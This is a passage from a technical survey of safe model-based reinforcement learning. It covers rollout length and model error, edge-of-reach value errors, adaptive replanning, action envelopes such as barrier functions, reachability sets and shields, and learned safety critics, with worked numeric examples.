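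The trained Hopper policy earned similar returns in the model and the real environment, so it showed little sign of model exploitation. Janner and colleagues suggest that short rollouts leave fewer errors to exploit. This result is weaker evidence for planners than for policies, because a planner picks the best of thousands of candidate sequences from one state, while a policy learns from many starting states at once.

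### The safe-horizon theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how short the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), must be to rule out value inversions by more than a chosen margin ε. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next state for any state and action, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. No such inversion exists if the effective horizon is at most

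H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

When ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps at δ = 0.01 and 101 steps at δ = 0.0001. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon about ninefold. The paper proves that the limit is tight, so any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same δ.

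The theorem's effective horizon depends only on γ, so shortening a planner's rollouts does not satisfy the theorem. The designer has to lower γ instead, which changes the objective. At a safe horizon of 11 steps, γ is about 0.909, and a reward or penalty 50 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight, so the planner would largely ignore a collision that far ahead.

The result is also hard to apply because δ measures the model's worst error anywhere. If a robot always moves one cell but in one state the model assigns probability 1 to moving two, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, even if every other prediction is perfect.

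### When the goal lies beyond the rollout

Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far ahead a planner with short rollouts can aim. At points in expert demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks, they compared the expert's next five control steps with 100 random alternatives. A world model predicted the outcome of each sequence. Each sequence's score was the smallest distance from any of its five predicted latents to the latent of a target image from later in the demonstration, so lower scores were better. They counted a target as within range if, on average across tasks, at most 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

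The range was between five and ten steps with five different image encoders, but the expert took between 16 and 53 steps to complete the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range. Training the predictor on five-step instead of one-step rollouts extended the range from five to ten steps with one encoder, and training on rollouts of up to 20 steps did not extend it further. Predicting all the way to the target extended the range to at least 20 steps, the longest distance in that test.

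Prediction error was not the main cause of the limit. The researchers replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so a perfect model would have improved success very little at that distance.

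The problem is the score, which is reliable only if every good action brings the robot closer to the target. A gripper may first have to move around an object to grasp it, which increases the distance. When the target is far beyond the rollout, good and bad plans may end about equally far from it.

The table gives success rates for complete tasks with one of the encoders. In the first five rows, the planner aims at an image of the finished task, and in the last row it aims at a series of nearby subgoals.

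| Rollout length | Target | Replans from a real observation after each step | Computation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Finished task | No | 1× | 23% |
| 5 steps | Finished task | Yes | 1× | 30% |
| 30 steps | Finished task | No | 6× | 36% |
| 30 steps | Finished task | Yes | 1× | 47% |
| 30 steps | Finished task | Yes | 6× | 52% |
| 5 steps | Subgoals 5 steps ahead | Yes | 1× | 76% |

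With equal computation, a 30-step planner can examine only a sixth as many rollouts as a 5-step planner, yet it succeeded more often. Replanning from real observations raised the success rate by only 7 percentage points with short rollouts, compared with 16 with long ones. The subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, and Alrasheed and colleagues call obtaining them without an expert an open problem.

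*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* gives evidence that a short rollout can be enough if plans are scored well. In TwoRoom, a planner that predicted 25 environment steps ahead reached 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. It scored plans by squared latent distance, which stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart and fell slightly beyond 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score. Replacing this distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps between two states raised success to 98%, with the same model and rollout length.

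A score based on straight-line distance, which ignored the wall between the two rooms, reached 88%. The learned estimate was 24% higher for positions on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant positions in the same room. These results agree with the simulator test, where even exact distances were a poor guide to progress.

TwoRoom is a very simple environment, however, and the learned estimate worked less well with a second, less accurate world model. It raised success with that model from 14% to only 34%, while the straight-line score reached 70%. A better score lets the planner use shorter rollouts, but it is another learned function whose errors the planner may exploit.

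### The minimum length for safety

A rollout must also be long enough to show a violation while the planner can still prevent it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. They assume that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. A planner with a perfect model and a rollout of at least H* steps can then recognise every irrecoverable state before entering it.

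Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Its planner predicts the car's motion perfectly and maintains speed as long as at least one plan avoids a collision within the rollout. With a 2-second rollout, the planner waits until the wall is about 30 metres away, because the car travels 30 metres in 2 seconds of full braking. The car then brakes as hard as it can but still hits the wall at 10 metres per second. With a 4-second rollout, it starts braking at 40 metres and stops in time.

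If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the car needs a 40-step rollout. With a one-step error of 0.01 metres and L = 1, the predicted position is off by at most 0.4 metres after 40 steps, and the planner can add a margin of that size. With L = 1.1, the limit is 4.4 metres, and a margin that wide could make ordinary driving impossible. In some systems, the rollout needed for safety may be longer than the model can predict reliably.

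Thomas and colleagues turn the safety requirement into a penalty whose size depends on H*. Once the agent enters a violation, it stays there and receives −C at every later step. Every safe action then has a higher value than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_min is the smallest reward. The penalty has to grow with H* because the agent may collect rewards for up to H* steps before the penalty begins, and by then discounting has reduced its weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, C must exceed 0.11. With H* = 100, it must exceed 1.7. If the designer also lowers γ to 0.9, as the safe-horizon theorem might suggest for an inaccurate model, it must exceed about 37,600.

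Enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. This penalty provably avoids that problem if the environment is deterministic, the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the real one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over an ensemble instead, because assuming the worst was too cautious and hindered exploration, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm they tested. With ten-step rollouts on simulated walking and hopping tasks, the algorithm earned rewards comparable to those of several safe-learning methods without a world model and committed far fewer violations.

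In practice, H* is usually unknown. A shorter rollout can be enough if the planner has another way to assess whether the last predicted state is recoverable, such as a safety critic.

### How short rollouts distort value estimates

Short rollouts can also corrupt the value function, the learned estimate of the return after the last predicted state. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction with the environment. They studied methods that start k-step rollouts from states in the dataset, much as MBPO does.

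For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered cells moves at most one cell per step. The dataset covers cells 0 to 5, and rollouts last three steps. A rollout from cell 5 can reach cell 6 after one step, cell 7 after two and cell 8 after three. The agent can therefore try actions from cells 6 and 7 within a rollout. Cell 8 is an edge-of-reach state because the agent can reach it only on the last step and never acts from there.

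Training updates the value of each state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state, so the value of cell 7 depends on the value of cell 8, which no update corrects. If the network values cell 8 at 50 when its true value is 0, the value of cell 7 rises to 49.5 with γ = 0.99. The agent learns to head for cell 8, and the error spreads back along the corridor. Because a neural network generalises between similar states, raising the value of cell 7 may also raise that of cell 8, and the estimates can grow without limit.

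Sims and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. The score of MOBILE, a leading method at the time, fell sharply on several benchmarks, although it should have risen if model error were the only problem. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, it fell from 87.7 to 7.2 on one dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and from 106.6 to 17.2 on one Hopper dataset. HalfCheetah was much less affected, with two of its three scores almost unchanged.

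MOBILE and similar methods subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The penalty was meant to discourage model exploitation, but it also kept the agent away from edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data. When the model was perfect, there was no uncertainty to penalize, and the value estimates exploded. In a simple two-dimensional test, correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states the agent sampled, solved the problem completely.

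Sims and colleagues proposed RAVL, which trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates. The estimates differ most at states that training never updates, so this lowers the values of edge-of-reach states in particular. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored 101.2 on the same Walker2d dataset. A planner that adds a value estimate to the end of each rollout could have the same fault if the value function was trained on truncated rollouts. In that case, upgrading to a more accurate world model could make a working system fail.

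### Long rollouts with an uncertainty cut-off

Ni and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the edge-of-reach problem and make rollouts much longer. The estimated return of an H-step rollout is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·V

where V is the estimated value of the last state. If V is too high by 50 and γ = 0.99, the error adds 47.5 to the total after 5 steps but only 6.7 after 200. A longer rollout replaces errors in the value function with errors in the world model, which is a good exchange as long as the model remains accurate.

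MBPO's failure with 500-step rollouts shows that fixed, long rollouts can fail. A common solution is to stop each rollout when the model becomes too uncertain. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) restricts rollouts to a set of states where the model is sufficiently accurate. Its method, MACURA, has a guarantee similar in form to MBPO's: if the policy's return in the model rises by more than a margin C, its real return also improves. C depends on the worst model error within that set, so choosing the set more strictly can reduce C.

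Checking each step separately can miss small errors that build up over a rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a limit on the running total. Its method, Infoprop, uses ensemble disagreement to estimate how much information about the real next state each prediction loses. It stops a rollout when one step's loss exceeds the 99th percentile of per-step losses in the real data, or when the total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is 0.02 bits, the total limit is 2 bits, so a rollout that loses 0.05 bits per step ends after 40 steps, even if every step is within the per-step limit.

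Infoprop also removes some of the randomness caused by model error from each prediction before using it for the next step. On Hopper, its rollouts lasted up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA, and the predicted data matched the real data more closely. It learned at least as well as MACURA on several tasks, but training was unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to the value functions, which probably overfitted to the predicted data.

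Ni and colleagues removed the fixed cap on rollout length. Their method, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 models and stops a rollout when their disagreement exceeds a threshold based on the dataset. At a threshold of 0.9, the rollout stops at the first step where disagreement is higher than for 90% of the data. If predicted steps resembled the data and were independent of each other, rollouts would average about 10 steps at 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99. At 1.0, a rollout stops only when disagreement exceeds the highest value in the dataset.

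The loosest threshold, 1.0, gave an average score of 80.1 across twelve standard datasets for simulated robots, compared with 69.6 at 0.999, 45.1 at 0.99 and 22.5 at 0.9. In most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The short-rollout versions failed because their value estimates were far too high, as expected from the edge-of-reach problem.

The case for long rollouts is strongest for methods like NEUBAY that don't penalise uncertainty. Methods that combine short rollouts with penalties still do as well or better on average. The best of them scored 83.6 on the same twelve datasets. In a set of maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best other method with a world model scored 64.9. NEUBAY did well on datasets with poor or varied behaviour, but was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. A small uncertainty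 penalty nearly doubled its score on one Hopper dataset, from 54.2 to 105.8.

NEUBAY may also be too risky for a safety-critical system. It maximises average return over the models in its ensemble, so it may try unfamiliar actions in operation to find out whether they work. In a simple example from the paper, an agent with data on only one of two slot-machine arms briefly tries the other. That does little harm at a slot machine, but on a robot an unfamiliar action could itself violate a safety constraint. All of these cut-offs also rely on uncertainty estimates, which can be unreliable in latent space.

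### Replanning when a plan goes stale

Accumulated error also affects how long a controller should follow a plan before making a new one. Replanning at every step limits the error but takes a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues show that the performance loss from reusing a plan for a fixed number of steps depends on the accumulated prediction error and on how strongly the system amplifies it. In the worst case, the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps.

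Their method, AdaReP, decides after each action whether to keep the current plan. It works with an existing world model and planner and needs no further training. It measures the mismatch d, the distance between the state that the model predicted and the one that the controller observes. It also estimates the sensitivity of the system, s, by dividing the change in state by the size of the action. The controller replans if d exceeds a threshold

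ε₀·exp(−α·d̄)·exp(−β·s̄)

where d̄ and s̄ are averages over recent steps, and ε₀, α and β are settings. The threshold becomes stricter when predictions have recently been poor or when small actions have large effects.

Suppose all three settings are 1 and the current and average mismatch are both 0.2. If the average sensitivity is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.50 and the controller keeps its plan. If the average sensitivity rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.11 and the same mismatch triggers a new plan. Similarly, when a robot arm opens a door, AdaReP replans more often near the hinge, where a small hand movement turns the door through a large angle, than farther out.

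On 30 simulated control tasks, AdaReP made 54.5% fewer calls to the world model than replanning at every step and matched its average score. With two image-based world models, it made 59.2% and 34.9% fewer calls when tuned to lose no more than two percentage points of success. On a real robot arm that opened doors and moved a T-shaped block, it made over 80% fewer calls and succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 of 50 for replanning at every step. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trials are evidence that AdaReP reduces computation but not that it improves reliability.

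When Cheng and colleagues added noise to the predictions, AdaReP replanned more often and kept its success rate. Blurred or noisy camera images caused unnecessary replanning, which wasted computation but did not reduce success. Failing to replan when it is needed would be more dangerous. Even a correct check may come too late, because the controller measures the mismatch between prediction and observation only after it has acted.

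## Action envelopes

Unlike replanning, an action envelope removes forbidden actions before the controller acts. The simplest envelope requires only the range of a motor. The most demanding requires a model of how the machine moves, a bound on that model's error and a set of safe states, but it can guarantee no violations while those assumptions hold.

### Fixed limits

A fixed limit confines every action to the same range in every state. The designer needs to know only the range, which may be everything the motors can deliver or something narrower. At each step, the controller compares each component of the action with its lower and upper limits.

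Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard clamping from smooth clamping. For a range of −1 to 1, a hard clamp leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 2 into 1. A smooth clamp such as the hyperbolic tangent turns 0.5 into 0.46 and 2 into 0.96. The smooth clamp distorts permitted actions a little, but it suits planners that follow gradients. Beyond a hard clamp's limit, the predicted cost no longer changes with the action, so the gradient is zero and the planner can't use it to move back into the range.

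A fixed action envelope guarantees only that each action stays within a set range, not that the resulting state is safe. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 12 m away will hit it in 1.2 seconds at zero acceleration, so any fixed range that includes zero permits the collision. Zero acceleration is harmless in itself and is dangerous here only because of the car's speed and distance from the obstacle.

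### Limits drawn from the training data

A world model is usually most reliable near its training data, so a designer can restrict the planner to actions that resemble those data. This requires a representative dataset but no physical knowledge of the machine. The simplest version clips each action to the range in the data, which Tian and colleagues found gave mixed results. Clipping checks each number separately, so if drivers in a dataset steered sharply only at low speed, it still allows sharp steering at high speed.

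A finer limit uses the model's own uncertainty. Antonakis and Kraïem (2026), in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, designed one for aircraft, which can behave very differently after a stall. Engineers normally set limits on quantities such as the angle of attack by hand. The new method replaces this work with four steps:

1. Train a neural network on recorded flight data to predict the next state.
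2. Estimate the uncertainty of the network's parameters by retraining it on resampled data.
3. At each step of a predicted flight, work out how much uncertainty this adds to the prediction.
4. Add a penalty to the plan's cost wherever that uncertainty exceeds ten times its level on the training data.

For a single predicted quantity, the penalty is half the square of the variance's excess over a limit, times a weight w. The limit is ten times the variance on the training data, so if that variance is 0.04, the limit is 0.4. A predicted step with a variance of 0.3 then has no penalty, and one with a variance of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.045w. Antonakis and Kraïem found that the factor of ten needs little tuning, because the uncertainty rises steeply just outside the data.

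The method relies on a penalty, so it gives no hard guarantee. Familiar actions can also be unsafe, since a dataset may contain crashes. If the dataset contains very little emergency braking, a strict data limit could exclude the one action that would prevent an accident.

### The braking limit

A state-dependent envelope permits different actions in different states. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule, while the safe set contains only states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules forever. A safe set must be control invariant, meaning that every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set. The envelope permits an action if the next state is also in the safe set.

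For the car, the safe set contains every state in which it can stop before the obstacle. Suppose it can brake at 5 m/s² and chooses a new acceleration a every 0.1 seconds. After one step, its speed is 10 + 0.1a and the obstacle is 11 − 0.005a metres away. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2·5) metres, so the envelope requires

(10 + 0.1a)²/10 ≤ 11 − 0.005a

This holds for accelerations up to about 4.8 m/s². The car may therefore speed up for one more step, but if it accelerates at that limit, it will need to brake fully from the next step onwards.

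The calculation assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s and is already too close, but the envelope still classifies the state as safe and permits acceleration. If the car holds its speed until the envelope requires braking, 10 m from the obstacle, it will hit it at about 4.5 m/s.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses the safe set as a formula. It assigns each state a number h, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside. The envelope permits an action if

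dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action, and α is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

For the car, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking, which is 12 − 10 = 2 m. At acceleration a, h changes at a rate of −10 − 2a. If α(h) = κh with a constant κ, the condition becomes a ≤ κ − 5. With κ = 1, the car must already brake at 4 m/s² or more. With κ = 5, it may hold its speed, and with κ = 10, it may accelerate at 5 m/s². A larger κ makes the envelope restrict acceleration later and more abruptly.

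The last figure slightly exceeds the limit of 4.8 m/s² from the braking calculation. The barrier condition assumes continuous control, but the car holds each action for 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates at 5 m/s² for that long, it needs 11.03 m to stop and has only 10.98 m. The designer has to use a discrete-time version of the condition or add a margin.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that a designer using barrier functions must know the equations of motion and a bound on any disturbance. If the motion depends linearly on the action, the condition is linear too, and a computer can quickly find the nearest permitted action. A system that starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions never leaves it. Finding the barrier function h is the hard part, especially when obstacles move, and the effort can grow exponentially with the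 number of state variables.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes the safe set from the equations of motion, so nobody has to guess a formula for it. In the Hamilton-Jacobi version, a program computes a value V for every state on a grid. V measures how close the system will come to failure if the controller does its best to avoid failure under the worst possible disturbances. In *DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025), V is positive in safe states. During operation, the controller looks up V, leaves the planner's action unchanged while V is positive, and switches to the action that best preserves V when V reaches zero.

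This guarantees safety against every disturbance within the assumed bound. But the computation uses a grid, which at 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and ten thousand trillion for eight. Krasowski and colleagues put the general limit at about four variables, although Borquez and colleagues managed six for a simulated quadrotor. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (Didier, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation took about 20 minutes per environment for a simple car model on a high-end graphics card, and describes it as infeasible for a car model with eight variables.

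Set-based reachability does part of the computation while the machine is operating. At each step, it computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach next and checks that the whole region lies in the safe set. If speeds up to 11 m/s are safe, a prediction of 10.5 ± 0.3 m/s passes and a prediction of 10.5 ± 0.6 m/s fails, even if the real speed would have been 10.6 m/s. The check can therefore reject safe actions, but it does not miss hazards as long as the error bounds are right. The computation required usually grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the method cannot handle sets of arbitrary shape.

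### Shields built from a formal rule

Some requirements are easier to write as rules than as distances. *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must never collide and must stop whenever the light is red. A shield turns such a rule into an envelope. A program first translates the rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the rule has held so far. The program then treats the future as a game against the environment and searches for the states from which the agent can always comply.

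Suppose a robot walks along a corridor of numbered cells. A conveyor belt starts at cell 5 and carries the robot one cell per step into a pool of acid at cell 9, whatever the robot does. The program marks cell 9 as losing. It then marks cell 8, because every action there leads to cell 9, and works back through cells 7, 6 and 5 in the same way. The robot can still turn back from cell 4, so that cell is safe, and the shield forbids only the step forward.

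The rule then holds at every step, as long as the designer's model of the environment is correct in every respect that matters for safety. Krasowski and colleagues note that the method suits only small sets of discrete states, because the work needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

Researchers have therefore replaced the full game with a short look-ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli describe one method that runs an accurate simulator for five steps and another that runs a learned world model for 15. If the conveyor belt were 20 cells long, neither method would reveal the acid before the robot stepped onto the belt.

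A shield that samples rollouts also gives only a statistical guarantee. With the true dynamics, Goodall and Belardinelli show that the number of rollouts needed to estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Estimating risk to within five percentage points at 99% confidence takes 1,060 rollouts. With a learned model, the result requires four times as many, and the model's one-step predictions must be within a total variation distance of the true probabilities equal to the allowed error divided by the number of look-ahead steps. For 15 steps, that distance is 0.0033 in every state. An error of five percentage points is still too large to enforce a 1% risk limit.

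### Harm that builds up over many steps

A control-invariant envelope excludes every sequence of actions that leads to a forbidden state, but it cannot prevent harm that depends on something the state leaves out. Suppose a drug pump may deliver up to 1 mg per step and a total of more than 10 mg is dangerous. Eleven doses of 1 mg are each permitted but together exceed the safe total, and no check on the current dose alone can prevent the overdose.

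The designer can fix this by adding the amount already delivered to the state, so that the envelope can permit the smaller of 1 mg and whatever remains of the 10 mg. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often extend the state in this way. A shield's automaton does the same for rules about past events. But each addition makes the safe set harder to compute, and the designer has to know in advance which totals matter.

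### Masking, projection and replacement

A controller can enforce an envelope in three ways. Masking lets the planner choose only from permitted actions. Projection swaps a forbidden action for the nearest permitted one. Replacement swaps it for a permitted action chosen at random or by a failsafe controller.

Masking is simple when the list of actions is short. Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 0.5, coasts with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2. If accelerating is outside the envelope, the mask sets its probability to zero and scales up the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Masking requires one safety check per action.

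Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range linearly onto the permitted one. If the full steering range is −30 to 30 degrees and the envelope permits −10 to 10, a request for 24 degrees becomes 8, but a request for 6, which was already permitted, becomes 2. This mapping works only if the full and permitted sets are boxes with the same centre. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) offers three more flexible masks. One moves actions along a straight line towards the centre of the permitted set, another chooses actions in a different set of coordinates, and the third sets the policy's probability to zero outside the permitted set. All three need the permitted set to be convex (without dents or holes), and the program must be able to compute its centre and boundary.

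The choice of method changes which actions a sampling planner tries. Suppose it draws steering angles evenly between −30 and 30 degrees and the envelope again permits −10 to 10. Masking and random replacement both spread the samples evenly over the permitted range. Projection puts a third of them at exactly −10 and another third at exactly 10. Failsafe replacement turns two thirds of them into the same failsafe action. If the planner samples some angles more often than others, linear masking keeps the shape of that distribution, while random replacement makes it more even.

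Another drawback of projection is that it often selects an action at the edge of the envelope. Krasowski and colleagues observed that such an action tends to leave few permitted actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly leave almost none. In the braking example, projection reduces a request for 6 m/s² to 4.8 m/s², after which only full braking is permitted.

### A benchmark of the three methods

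Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. Every method used the same precomputed safe set. The table shows the average reward of policies trained with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TD3. Values closer to zero are better. In the rows with a penalty, the policy also lost reward during training whenever the envelope changed its action.

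| Enforcement | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Failsafe replacement | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
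| Failsafe replacement with penalty | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

Without an envelope, violation rates were 94% for PPO with continuous actions and 95% for TD3. No policy with an envelope had any violations. This confirms the software worked, but it was expected because the simulated disturbances never exceeded the bound used to compute the safe set.

Averaged over five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward, and Krasowski and colleagues also recommend it for its simplicity. But the ranking varied between algorithms. Masking was the worst method for PPO with continuous actions and the best for TD3. With discrete actions, the results varied so much between runs that most of the differences mean little. The methods differed more clearly in how often they intervened. With another algorithm, SAC, projection changed 52% of the policy's actions and random replacement only 5%.

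*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why projection can hinder learning. If the limit is 4.8 m/s², requests for 5.5 and 8 both become 4.8 and receive the same reward, a problem the paper calls action aliasing. The learned value is then flat across the forbidden region, so the policy gets no signal pointing back to the permitted one. A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the requested and executed actions restores that signal.

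Aliasing can stop learning altogether. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

### Enforcing the envelope inside the search

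The quadrotor benchmark tested learned policies, which do not search for a plan at each step. For planners, it also matters whether the envelope acts during the search or only on its result. If it acts only on the result, the planner compares plans that the controller will not carry out. For example, the planner may choose a route for its speed, and the filter may then block that route at every step.

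Borquez and colleagues tested both arrangements with the sampling planner MPPI and a precomputed reachable set. Their method, DualGuard, checks every step of every rollout and substitutes the safe action wherever the sampled one would leave the safe set, so the planner scores only safe rollouts.

A simulated car had to cross a ten-metre square with 40 round obstacles. With 1,000 samples per plan, DualGuard reached the goal in 99 of 100 episodes, while three planners that corrected only the final action reached it in 74 to 83. None of the four collided, but the other three often ran out of time. With 60 samples, DualGuard reached the goal in 96 episodes. The other three reached it in only 55 to 70, because many of their samples ended in obstacles and contributed little to the plan. A planner with only a penalty for entering obstacles collided in 50 episodes with 1,000 samples and in 89 with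 60.

The advantage was smaller on a simulated quadrotor, where DualGuard succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 65% and 68% for two planners with a filter on the output. On a real miniature car, DualGuard averaged 1.10 m/s, while the other planners that stayed on the track averaged 1.03 or 1.04 m/s. The extra checks raised computing time per plan from about 1.8 to 2.5 milliseconds.

MPPI averages its rollouts, so the plan can be unsafe even if every rollout is safe. If half the rollouts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may hit it. DualGuard therefore runs a second check on the final action.

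Didier and colleagues build the constraint into the averaging step instead. They show that MPPI's average is the plan with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the samples, so they minimise the same sum subject to the safety constraints. If two equally weighted samples steer 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, their ordinary average is straight ahead. If an obstacle rules out anything within 5 degrees of straight ahead, the constrained plan steers 5 degrees to either side. On a similar obstacle course, a planner that combined this step with DualGuard's sampling reached the goal without a collision in 96% of episodes, compared with 91% for DualGuard alone.

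### When no permitted action remains

In theory, a system that starts in a control-invariant set always has a permitted action, but in practice a disturbance may exceed its bound, an obstacle may appear or the system may start outside the set. On the wet road, an envelope with the correct braking limit of 4 m/s² permits no action, because even after one step of full braking the car would need 11.52 m to stop and have only 11.02 m left.

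Rounding errors can also leave the projection problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues found that this sometimes happened, which is one reason they advise against projection. They suggest reusing the previous solution or switching to a failsafe controller. Didier and colleagues instead soften the constraints so that the optimiser can return an action that violates them. This keeps the controller running but gives up the guarantee.

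The designer has to decide in advance what the controller does in this case. If it sends the planner's action through by default, the car may hit the obstacle at full speed. If it brakes as hard as it can, the car still hits the obstacle, but at 2 m/s.

### Margins for model error

To keep the guarantee when the model is imperfect, the designer assumes the worst error that could occur. An envelope that assumes 4 m/s² of braking instead of 5 remains valid on the wet road, but it lowers the speed limit everywhere. At 12 m from the obstacle, the highest speed it allows falls from 11.0 to 9.8 m/s. If the envelope also has to cover ice, with only 2 m/s² of braking, the limit falls to 6.9 m/s, even on dry days.

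The envelope also needs margins for measurement errors. Suppose the car's speed sensor may be off by 0.2 m/s and its distance sensor by 0.5 m. With 4 m/s² of braking, a measured speed of 10 m/s then requires a measured distance of 13.5 m instead of 12.5 m.

Learning the bound from data can reduce this caution. The designer measures how far the real machine has departed from the model and uses the largest departure as the bound. This bound holds only for conditions like those in the data, so one learned on dry roads may not hold when the car brakes on ice. Some methods replace the fixed bound with a statistical model of the error, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that this rules out a hard guarantee.

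Simplified models also need margins. Didier and colleagues could not compute a reachable set for their detailed racing car model, which included sliding tyres, so they used the set from the simple car model to guide the samples and had an optimiser impose the constraints on the detailed model. Over 50 random obstacle layouts, the complete method had no collisions and one timeout. Removing any one of the three ways the method passes information between the sampler and the optimiser raised the collision rate to between 8% and 42%. Safety therefore depended on the optimiser finding a good solution in time, which no theorem guaranteed.

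If the state omits an obstacle, a braking check uses the distance to the wrong object, and no margin can correct for that. Wang and colleagues describe world models that predict the positions of objects, which at least provide the distances the check needs. A latent state does not contain these distances in readable form, so a designer who wants a braking limit has to extract them with another learned component or measure them separately.

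One response is to learn the whole filter from experience. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for CartPole and a simulated walker. In its tests, learning the filter's coefficients directly, as an earlier method had done, did not produce a reliable filter. Without a term that discourages unnecessary corrections, the filter worked but restricted the controller more than it needed to. Only the full combination of design choices performed well on both safety and control.

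## Safety critics: learning to predict constraint violations

An action envelope works only if someone can describe the unsafe states in measurable terms, such as distance and speed. There is no formula for the states from which an open bag of sweets will spill, but people can easily recognise a spill in a photograph. A safety critic learns from labelled examples, such as photographs of spills, to estimate how likely or how near a violation is. It can cover any hazard that people or sensors can label, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and its errors matter most in situations that rarely appear in its training data.

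### Two targets for a critic

One common target is the discounted probability of a future violation under a particular policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it step by step:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c(s) is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over random outcomes.

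The other target is the one that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes on a grid, the worst margin reached under the safest possible policy. A margin function l(z) is positive in permitted states and negative in violations. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version that a network can learn, the discounted safety Bellman equation:

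V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min{l(z), max over actions of V(next z)}

The minimum is the worst margin along the trajectory, and taking the maximum means assuming that the controller acts as well as it can from now on. If V is negative, a violation is unavoidable.

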